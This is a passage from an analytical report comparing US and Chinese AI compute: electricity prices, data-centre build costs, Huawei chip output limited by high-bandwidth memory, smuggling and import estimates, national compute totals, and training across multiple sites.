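A 1 GW site running at full power all year uses 8.76 TWh, so each cent off the price saves about $88 million. A difference of 5 cents saves about $440 million:

**8.76 billion kWh × $0.05 ≈ $440 million a year**

The equipment costs far more than cheap electricity saves. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 170 MW Horinger site cost $6.4 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $7.5 billion per gigawatt each year, and the electricity saving is about 6% of that.

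The true share could be higher. Epoch AI's estimate for the VNET site in Ulanqab also works out to $38 billion per gigawatt, which suggests the estimate uses a standard rate rather than actual Chinese equipment prices. ChinaTalk uses much lower prices, which imply about $16 billion per gigawatt for a site with Huawei's CloudMatrix. At that cost, the saving would be about 13% of the yearly capital cost.

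Epoch AI's model of an American site with 1 GW of IT power gives a similar result. The site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Electricity, including for cooling, accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%, assuming the chips run at 71% of full power on average. The share would fall to less than 5% if the chips were replaced every three years and rise to just over 8% if they lasted seven. So even free electricity would make American compute less than 10% cheaper.

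Chinese sources often give much higher percentages. Electricity makes up 50% to 60% of a data centre's operating costs according to a government research centre cited by Global Times, and 60% to 70% according to Dagong, a Chinese rating agency. These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's because operating costs exclude the chips and the building. They matter most to companies that run data centres for customers who bring their own servers, because a site with cheap electricity can determine whether those companies make a profit.

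According to Mint, cheap electricity has helped DeepSeek and other Chinese companies develop good models at lower cost than American companies. If electricity is less than a tenth of the cost of compute, cheap power can explain only a small part of the difference in cost.

### When the price advantage survives

Cheap electricity saves China money only if it more than offsets the lower efficiency of its chips. If a Huawei system needs 2.5 times as much power as Nvidia's chips for the same work, electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs as much per unit of compute as electricity at 12.5 cents would with Nvidia's chips. China therefore spends less on electricity for the same work only if its price is below the American price divided by 2.5. The last column uses a factor of 4.3, the estimated efficiency gap between Horinger's planned 2028 building and Colossus 2.

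| American price (cents per kWh) | Chinese price must be below, at 2.5 times the power | At 4.3 times the power |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (Houston) | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 (cheapest in northern Virginia) | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 8.3 (data-centre average) | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 9.6 (industrial average) | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Ulanqab's usual price of about 5 cents is too high to give China an advantage in any row. A 3-cent contract gives China an advantage over the average American data centre, but not over one in Houston or the cheapest in northern Virginia. Even that advantage disappears if China needs 4.3 times the power.

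Electricity for a 1 GW American site would cost about $730 million a year at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A Huawei site with the same compute would need 2.5 GW, which would cost $1.16 billion at Ulanqab's 5.3 cents, or $430 million more than the American site. At 3 cents, the Huawei site's electricity would cost about $660 million, or $70 million less than the American site's.

A Chinese data centre with Nvidia chips keeps the full price advantage, though it can't get the subsidy. Cheap power therefore helps Chinese companies most when they have the chips that the US government restricts.

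ChinaTalk compared the costs of a Chinese and an American 400 MW site over three years. Electricity costs about $350 million at the Chinese site and just under $600 million at the American one, amounts ChinaTalk calls "rounding errors". Total costs, including buildings, chips and staff, are about $6.9 billion for the Chinese site and $10.4 billion for the American one. But the American site does nearly twice as much computing, after adjusting for memory speed, so it gets about 30% more computing per dollar. If the Chinese site's electricity were free, that lead would shrink only to about 23%.

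### Building costs and construction times

Data centres are also cheaper to build in China. In 2025 a data centre without its chips cost $9.8 per watt in Phoenix and Columbus and $13.3 in Silicon Valley (Turner & Townsend, *Data centre construction cost trends*, 2025), compared with $6.12 in Shanghai (Ngo, *Singapore ranked world’s 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction*, 2025). These prices are for air-cooled sites. In the United States, the liquid cooling that dense AI servers need adds 7% to 10%.

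Building in Shanghai costs about $3.7 billion less per gigawatt than building in Phoenix. Epoch AI's method annualizes building costs at about 13%, which includes the cost of capital. At that rate, the saving is about $480 million a year per gigawatt, equivalent to cutting the price of electricity by slightly more than 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Less efficient chips reduce this saving too, because a site with 2.5 times the power needs roughly 2.5 times the cooling and electrical equipment, which makes up about 80% of construction costs. At Shanghai's price, 2.5 GW would cost $15.3 billion, compared with $9.8 billion for 1 GW in Phoenix. Goldman Sachs estimates that building around Ulanqab costs about 20% less than in China's big cities, but at that discount 2.5 GW would still cost about $12 billion.

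China also builds data centres faster. New ones around Ulanqab typically take 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States, according to the Financial Times report. Caixin Global gives 6 to 12 months for China, 12 to 24 for the United States and up to 30 for Europe. Alibaba Cloud says it can build a data centre from factory-made modules in 100 days, though this probably excludes preparing the site and connecting it to the grid.

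Recent projects suggest that the longer estimates are more realistic. Centrin Data opened a site in Ulanqab 16 months after breaking ground. At Horinger, crews began clearing land in October 2023 and the first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch AI finds that buildings there take about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation.

Getting a site running a few months sooner can be worth more than years of cheap electricity. A 1 GW American site costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $700 million a month, so a year's electricity savings of $440 million would cover less than three weeks of that cost. This overstates the cost of a delay if the company hasn't bought the chips yet, but chips that sit in storage lose value as newer ones come out. Getting power sooner is also better than getting it cheaper in Newkirk and colleagues' model,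 which counts lost compute as a cost.

Immediate access to power is therefore China's most valuable energy advantage, but only for companies that have chips ready to install. A Chinese company that finishes a building six months early gains little if it then waits six months for Huawei to deliver its chips.

### Old chips and cheap tokens

Electricity matters more once a company has paid for its chips, because running them is then worthwhile as long as they earn more than the cost of power and upkeep. An H100 uses about 1.3 kW including cooling, which costs 11 cents an hour at the average price American data centres pay and 7 cents in Ulanqab. H100s rent for $2.40 an hour, so the 4-cent difference is less than 2% of the rent. If newer chips eventually pushed the rent down to 10 cents, an American owner would switch the chip off, while an owner in Ulanqab could keep running it if upkeep were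 low enough.

Cheap electricity at certain hours is also most useful to owners of old or underused chips. The equipment at a 1 GW site costs $7.5 billion a year, or about $860,000 an hour. The electricity to run it costs about $180,000 an hour during Henan's most expensive hours, so pausing useful work on new chips to avoid the peak makes little sense. A site with spare capacity can move work to cheaper hours and still get all of it done.

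Power prices also matter for low-margin inference. Caixin's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China's AI Edge* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.1 to 0.3 kWh per million tokens, while an industry insider's figure in Global Times works out at about 0.6 kWh. Even at the higher figure, running the same chips on power at Ulanqab's price rather than the US industrial average saves only about 2.6 cents per million tokens. That is a small share of revenue for a company charging $1 per million tokens, but about a quarter for one charging 10 cents.

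Chinese AI companies were in "a race to the bottom on prices" in late 2025, according to Reuters. Since then, token prices in China have doubled and usage has tripled, according to figures in Global Times. As long as customers want more tokens than the available chips can produce, companies have more to gain from running more chips than from paying less for electricity.

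## How many chips China can get, and when power would start to matter

Chinese companies get AI chips from domestic factories, from foreign companies selling under American export rules, and from smugglers who bring in chips those rules ban. By the end of 2026, China should have roughly 3.5 million H100 equivalents within its borders, about a tenth of what the United States has.

### Why memory limits Huawei

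Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that are each several times as powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia. Using the high end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that share to only 6%.

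Customers would buy more Ascend chips if they could. The price of the 950PR, Huawei's main 2026 chip, has reportedly risen about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main reason Huawei can't make more AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market, and the United States stopped them from selling HBM to China at the end of 2024. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks shortly before the ban, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows where Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips. The last column multiplies Epoch AI's unit estimates by each chip's H100e rating.

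| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory that isn't HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Over 40% of this compute depends on foreign HBM. About as much comes from the 950PR, which avoids HBM but reads its memory at half the speed of the 910C. The slower memory matters little in the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once, but it slows the second stage, when the chip writes the answer token by token and keeps rereading the model from memory.

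Chinese HBM contributes little so far. In November, no Chinese company could make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, the country's largest maker of working memory, had reportedly begun trial production of an advanced type, though. If Huawei got no Chinese HBM this year, its output would fall to about 760,000 H100e.

HBM is hard to make because every layer of the stack has to work. If each layer succeeds 95% of the time, only 66% of eight-layer stacks will work.

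Other Chinese chip designers need HBM too. Chinese customers want 4.2 million domestic AI chips this year but can get 2.6 million, mainly because of the HBM shortage, according to an estimate cited by 陳 in *這回不卡EUV！彭博：中企國產AI晶片預算佔比升至46% 但HBM供給缺口高達160萬顆*.

### How much low yields matter

Yield is the share of dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, that work. Defects land at random across the wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. A simple formula describes this:

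**yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)**

In Epoch AI's example, a process with a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip would have a yield of only 12% for an 800 mm² AI chip. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 18% for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 mm², and 35% for the 950's dies, which are about 400 mm². Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller for this reason, even though the chip has a lower H100e rating than the 910C.

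The lowest estimate of SMIC's actual yield is 26%, which Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* attributes to the Washington think tank CNAS. Blablová and Rahman put the yield below 50%.

Low yields make Huawei's chips expensive, but they probably don't yet limit how many it can make. A standard wafer fits about 140 of the 950's dies, and each chip needs two. At a 26% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would make more than 4 million chips a year, well above Huawei's 1.5 million.

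China makes just under 20,000 such wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. SemiAnalysis gave a much higher figure, 45,000 by the end of 2025 for SMIC alone. Phone chips use some of this capacity, but Huawei would still run out of HBM before it ran out of processor dies.

### What Epoch AI expects after 2026

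Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In that case, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million.

The forecast already assumes that CXMT expands quickly, from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In July 2026, 陳 reported that CXMT was still at about 5,000 a month.

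Nvidia's output exceeds what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM because Nvidia has more memory and its chips do more computing with each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and does 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so the total gap is about 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much HBM but do 9 times as much computing per gigabyte, so the gap would still be about 100 times. More memory will help Huawei, but its weaker chips will increasingly limit its output.

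Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case for 2030 in which China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

McGuire reached a similar conclusion in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire assumed Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected. Huawei's compute output would still be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The two analyses aren't fully independent, because both rely on the companies' published plans. Huawei has since moved its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to ServerNews, but an earlier launch doesn't give Huawei more HBM.

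Other Chinese companies together shipped about as many AI chips as Huawei in 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Most of their chips are weaker than Huawei's, and Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute to Huawei. If that share holds, China as a whole will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026.

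### Licensed imports and the H200

China has legally bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign AI chips since 2020, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Nearly half of that comes from about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, each of which counts as only 0.15 H100e because its arithmetic is slow.

But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's total would rise by about 1.3 million. H100e figures therefore understate how many users China can serve.

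These sales largely stopped in 2025. The United States banned the H20 in April and lifted the ban in July, but China then restricted imports itself. In December the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power and counts as about one H100e.

Under a January 2026 rule, American officials consider each application to sell H200s to China separately. The exporter has to show that the sale won't take chips from American customers, the Chinese customer must have procedures for complying with export rules, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that the rule gives no method for judging whether a sale would take chips from American customers.

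Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to China in the first half of 2026. The Chinese government also discourages imports, and has reportedly told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips. The research firm TrendForce now expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90% of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, up from about 50% in its December 2025 forecast. Much of that change comes from the loss of imports, since Chinese companies still can't make enough chips to meet demand.

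### Estimating what smugglers bring in

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to legitimate buyers, and comes to about 280,000 H100e. Half of that comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

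Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of smuggling. The total would then be about 1.1 million if every allegation were true, but Epoch AI reduces the estimate to 530,000 because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where reselling the banned chips is legal. Journalists have found dozens of dealers, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others thousands at a time. Multiplying the likely number of dealers by their likely sales, and adding chips that users import themselves, gives about 700,000 H100e.

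The two results are close, but the inputs are uncertain. Investigators could be detecting anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling. Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Smuggling through Malaysia alone could therefore account for more than a quarter of the median estimate.

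### Why national totals differ

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they include different chips. The table assumes a world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025.

| Chips included | China's total (million H100e) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, end of 2025 | 1.2 | 6% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.9 | 9% |
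| The same plus chips rented abroad, April 2026 | 2.8 | 14% |

The first two totals come from Epoch AI's smuggling report. The third is ChinaTalk's and has a 90% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of its total to rented chips. Without them, its estimate would be at most 1.9 million H100e inside China, the same as Epoch AI's.

Similarly, Epoch AI's analysis of customs records found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The lower figure of 5% appears in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's data on who owns chips, and those data leave out smuggled chips.

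A second ChinaTalk article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, reached a total of 2.8 million H100e by estimating demand. It estimated that Chinese AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100e, then assumed that China uses only 20% of its chips at any moment. The match is weak evidence because the 20% is largely a guess. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

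Totals for later in 2026 are higher because China has acquired more chips. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts the current total at 4.6 million H100e, including 1 million rented abroad, which leaves 3.6 million inside China. This is plausible, since the 1.9 million at the end of 2025, plus 1.1 million from domestic production and last year's smuggling figure of 480,000, comes to about 3.5 million.

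Another recent estimate is higher. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about 1.2 million H100e, a fifth of the total, which implies about 6 million overall and 4.8 million inside China.

Official Chinese figures are lower. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing at the end of September, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, so if this counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100e. The official count may leave out smuggled chips, and adding about a million of them would bring it close to the institute's figure.

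The institute expects China's total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented. That may be too high, because the United States restricted such rentals in November.

### Why the gap is smaller in gigawatts

The United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, but its lead in data-centre power is much smaller. SemiAnalysis puts China's completed data centres at 24 GW and expects the United States to have 56 GW by the end of 2026, or 2.3 times as much.

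Less efficient chips explain much of the difference. Europe 2031 puts China's share of global AI compute at 11.5% measured in gigawatts but only 5% measured in H100e, which means China uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as the rest of the world. At that ratio, a tenfold lead over China in compute would correspond to a fourfold lead in AI power.

The rest of the difference comes from counting data centres that don't run AI. The gigawatt totals include those used for ordinary websites and storage, as well as finished halls that are still empty. In July 2026 Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were filling new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because domestic and imported chips were scarce, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*.

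### A model with two limits

A country can't run more chips than it has, or more than it can power. Its compute is therefore the lower of two limits:

**national compute = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available to AI ÷ power per H100e)**

The table applies this to both countries, leaving out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Ranges are in brackets.

| | Chips available (million H100e) | Power they need (GW) | Power available to AI (GW) | Resulting compute (million H100e) | Tighter limit |
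|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, end of 2026 | 3.6 (2.6–4.8) | 9 (7–12) | 12 (8–16) | 3.6 (2.6–4.8) | chips |
| United States, end of 2026 | 33 (29–36) | 40 (35–43) | 34 (28–40) | 28 (23–33) | power, narrowly |
| China, 2030 | 10 (8–30) | 25 (20–75) | 50 (35–70) | 10 (8–28) | chips |
| United States, 2030 | 410 (300–600) | 205 (150–300) | 120 (90–165) | 240 (180–330) | power |

The table's 2026 figure for China, 3.6 million chips, comes from the Institute for Progress. The American figure is based on the world total, which was 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia is adding 23 million this year, and Google added 2 million in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That suggests a world total of about 50 million by the end of 2026, and the American share of 72% would be 36 million. The table uses 33 million because some of the newest chips won't be installed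 by then.

The power available to AI is SemiAnalysis's figure for data-centre capacity minus the share used for ordinary computing, which is assumed to be half in China and 40% in the United States. Each H100e needs about 2.5 kW in China, including cooling, based on Huawei's Horinger site, and about 1.2 kW in the United States.

The 2030 figures are much less certain. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 10,524 exaflops for China's chips, or about 10 million H100e at 16 bits. The high end of 30 million assumes Epoch AI's optimistic case for HBM. The figure of 50 GW of power assumes that China builds all 50 GW of data centres that companies have planned or announced, and that ordinary computing uses 24 GW of the resulting total.

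The American chip figure for 2030 comes from Europe 2031's forecast, which implies about 300 GW of AI data centres worldwide that year, with just under 70% in the United States. The power figure is the Berkeley laboratory's 148 GW of grid connections, minus 28 GW for ordinary computing. By 2030, each American H100e should need about 0.5 kW, because newer chips are more efficient. The Chinese figure stays at 2.5 kW per H100e, which may be generous given how much power the Ascend 950DT uses.

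In 2026 the two American limits are so close that small errors could change which one is tighter, and the evidence is mixed too. CNAS (2026) found in May that technology companies mostly named chip manufacturing as their bottleneck. An executive at Broadcom said TSMC was reaching its capacity limits. By the autumn, Nvidia was saying that there were more chips than places to put them.

China's chip and power limits also overlap in 2026, but other evidence clearly points to chips as the tighter limit. Data halls are filling slowly because there aren't enough chips, and Huawei can't meet its orders.

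In the model, power limits US compute in both years, yet the United States still has about 8 times China's compute in 2026 and 24 times in 2030. Actual US compute would probably be somewhat higher than the table shows, because owners short of power would switch off their least efficient chips first. They would also order fewer chips, so the model doesn't imply that 170 million H100e would sit idle in 2030.

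### What would make power decisive

If 50 GW were available to AI and each H100e needed 2.5 kW, China would reach its power limit at 20 million H100e, more than five times what it has now.

Getting more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most likely way for China to have enough chips for power to matter. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Running that one year's production would take 30 to 45 GW, more than all of China's data centres can draw today.

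China's plans for processor wafers would have an even larger effect if it had enough memory to match. Nikkei's sources say China wants to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. If the first 100,000 a month all went to Ascend 950s at a yield of 26% to 50%, they would produce 22 to 43 million chips a year, or 11 to 21 million H100e. Running those chips would take roughly 50 to 90 GW, nearly all the firm capacity China now adds in a year. Power would then matter a great deal, and China would be better placed than any other country to provide it.

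Better lithography would let China make more chips, and each would need less power, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this before 2030. At today's American average of 1.2 kW per H100e, 50 GW could run about 42 million H100e instead of 20 million.

**Large exports** would let China use its spare power sooner. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in one year and 4.5 million in the next. These chips would triple the compute inside China and need 10 to 13 GW of power. China has about 3 GW unused in the model and another 20 GW of data centres under construction or planned, so it could probably install all the chips within two or three years.

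China's electricity would be an advantage in that case, because it could run chips that the United States had no room for. With American data centres full, exports to China could also be easier to approve, since they would delay fewer American orders. But the Institute for Progress would still count a sale as taking chips from Americans if making the exported chips used factory capacity that could have made better chips for American buyers.

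**A halt in American construction** would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. If the United States stayed at 34 GW of AI power from the end of 2026 to 2030, companies would still replace old chips with better ones in the same buildings. At 0.5 kW per H100e, they would have 68 million H100e, nearly seven times the 10 million China is expected to have and more than three times the 20 million it could power. China would need both an American halt and far better chips of its own to take the lead.

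There is little sign of such a halt so far. Bloomberg's report on delayed American projects relied on the research firm Sightline Climate, which found only about 5 GW being built. SemiAnalysis disputes this, saying satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone are building more than that.

### How earlier forecasts have held up

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that, through 2030, power would probably limit the largest AI training runs before chips did. The forecast mainly concerned American companies and could still prove right, although Epoch AI now considers power less of a bottleneck. In China, chip supply became the limit first.

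Musk predicted that by the end of 2026 there would be more chips than places to run them, except in China. He was largely right about the direction. Nvidia's comments support the prediction, and in the model the US has slightly more chips than the available power can run. Musk was also right that China could power more chips than it has.

His other prediction, that China will far exceed everyone else in AI compute, looks wrong so far. China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022, and Nvidia is increasing its output much faster than Huawei. Electricity would also become a problem long before China caught up. In the model, the United States has 240 million H100e in 2030. At 2.5 kW per H100e, China would need 600 GW to match that, nearly 40% of its record peak demand.

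## What abundant power offers for training, for deployment and abroad

China's spare electricity is more useful for running AI models than for training the most advanced ones. Models can run on older chips at many sites, but training a leading model takes a very large number of fast chips working together, and few sites in China have enough of them.

| | Pretraining a leading model | Inference |
|---|---|---|
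| Chips that work together | tens or hundreds of thousands | from one to a few hundred per copy of the model |
| When a chip fails | the whole run may stop | one copy of the model may stop |
| Power demand | nearly constant, at one or a few sites | follows users' demand, at many sites |
| Older chips | hard to combine with newer ones | useful while they earn more than they cost to run |

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text. In later stages, developers have the model attempt many tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts is a form of inference, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that this work is easier to divide up than pretraining. As developers use more of their compute for it, China's scattered and varied chips become more useful for training too.

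### Running models on Chinese chips

An operator can split inference between two kinds of chip. Huawei's 950PR can process the user's prompt despite its slow memory, and chips with faster memory, such as the Nvidia H20s already in China, can then generate the answer.

Chinese AI services were processing 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. At the estimates given earlier of 0.1 to 0.6 kWh per million tokens, that takes between 0.6 and 3.5 GW on average. The high end works out as follows:

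**140 million × 0.6 kWh ÷ 24 hours = 3.5 GW**

Over a year, 3.5 GW comes to about 31 TWh, or 0.3% of the electricity China generates. If usage grew tenfold and efficiency stayed the same, meeting that demand would require up to 35 GW, about a third of the firm capacity China adds in a year. But at 2.5 kW per H100e, it would require 14 million H100e, nearly four times what China has. More efficient models and chips would reduce both amounts.

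The shortage of compute seems to limit the size of Chinese AI companies more than the quality of their models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has 10 to 16 times as much AI compute, depending on the estimate. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week.

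One reason for the small gap in quality is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP) considers it a key factor. A company that distils an American model gets some of the benefit of American compute without owning the chips.

Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Goldman Sachs projected that Chinese internet companies would invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI computing this year, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Part of the difference comes from export controls, because Chinese companies can't buy the chips those controls cover.

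### Whose electricity an open model uses

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is about 1 TB and takes a little over two hours to download on a 1-gigabit connection.

Once a developer releases an open model, it supplies neither the chips nor the electricity that others use to run it. If a company in Texas runs a DeepSeek model in a local data centre, the power comes from the Texas grid and the chips are probably Nvidia's. China's electricity supply and its shortage of chips therefore have almost no effect on how far its open models can spread.

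Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American data centres are helping these Chinese models spread. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted Chinese models, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

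Publishing the weights makes it harder for a developer to earn money, because customers can run the model without paying the developer. That leaves the developer less to spend on chips for the next model. The US government could also restrict Chinese models. The House report recommends barring them from federal contract work, and a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers fear a ban, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

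Chinese companies can instead use Chinese electricity by running the models at home and selling access to foreign users, a business known as "token outbound". *"Experts" wrong again*, a blog post by kdwalmsley, reports a round trip of 32.7 milliseconds between Singapore and Shantou, in Guangdong, and argues that this makes China much faster than the United States for users in Singapore. The figure is plausible, since the cities are about 2,800 km apart, but a round trip to California would take only about a tenth of a second longer, which few chatbot users would notice.

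Price is a better reason to buy tokens from China, although electricity makes up little of it. At $1 per million tokens, 1 kWh that costs about 5 cents in Ulanqab produces between $1.70 and $10 worth of tokens. Exporting tokens is a profitable way to use electricity, but it takes up chips that Chinese customers could otherwise use.

### Training across distant sites

A company that can't get enough power at one site can train a model across several. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of data. Each site then calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments with one entry for each parameter. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, apply the same update to every copy and start on the next batch.

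Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested splitting the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. In October 2025 Epoch AI assessed whether training across multiple sites could support a 10 GW run, which would need about ten times the power of today's largest site. Such a run would use about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs and perform 5 × 10²⁸ calculations in 100 days.

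The study places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of optical fibre. The AI model has 72 trillion parameters and takes 4.8 seconds to process each batch. The researchers wanted each exchange of data between sites to take no more than about 5% of that time, or a quarter of a second.

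The exchange time depends on the distance and on the amount of data. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km. With 16 bits per parameter and links that carry 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second:

**72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds**

The run would therefore take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The delay would be smaller if the sites could exchange part of the data while still computing.

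Each link would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. To provide this, the company would lay 120 pairs of fibres side by side. Installing the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches about $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 0.2% of what the data centres and their chips would cost.

An ordinary internet connection would be far too slow to link gigawatt training sites. In one second, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could exchange the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) therefore treats projects that pool computers over the internet separately from gigawatt sites with their own fibre.

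The study is weaker on power supply than on the network. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, runs at 2% of its capacity over the year because the grid uses it only at peak times, and at those times the grid couldn't spare it for a data centre. Each site would have to cut its demand at the local peak or bring its own backup. Epoch AI accepts that these plants probably couldn't provide so much capacity, and uses them to indicate how much power might be available nearby.

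Training across sites also requires more complicated software and permits in many states, and it depends on links that can fail. Companies will probably build single sites as large as they can before they try this at this scale. Microsoft is already preparing for it with a network that would let data centres in different regions train one model together.

Linking data center sites mainly helps the United States, where companies have many chips but can't always power them in one place. China can more easily find gigawatts of power at a single site, and linking sites doesn't give it more chips.

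Training one model across several sites could help China use the chips it has, because they are scattered over many data centres. Huawei's Horinger site and the VNET site in Ulanqab have about 204,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) between them. Together they could train a larger model than either could alone, but they have less than a fifth of the compute of Colossus 2. Even all the chips Huawei makes in 2026, about 880,000 H100e, would fall short of that one American site.

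The network itself wouldn't be an obstacle for China. If each batch takes about five seconds, a trillion-parameter model would need a link of 64 terabits a second, which two pairs of fibres could carry. According to Introl, a data-centre contractor, China opened a research network in December 2025 that joins 40 cities with 55,000 km of fibre and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That efficiency is possible for some work, but the figure means little without knowing the size of the model and how often the sites exchange data.

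### Why Chinese companies rent chips abroad

American companies use data centres in South-East Asia for power and sites that are scarce at home, while Chinese companies, which have plenty of power at home, use them for access to Nvidia chips.

The rental business grew out of an ambiguity in the export rules. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule didn't specify whether the ban covered exports to a data centre that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of AI chips.

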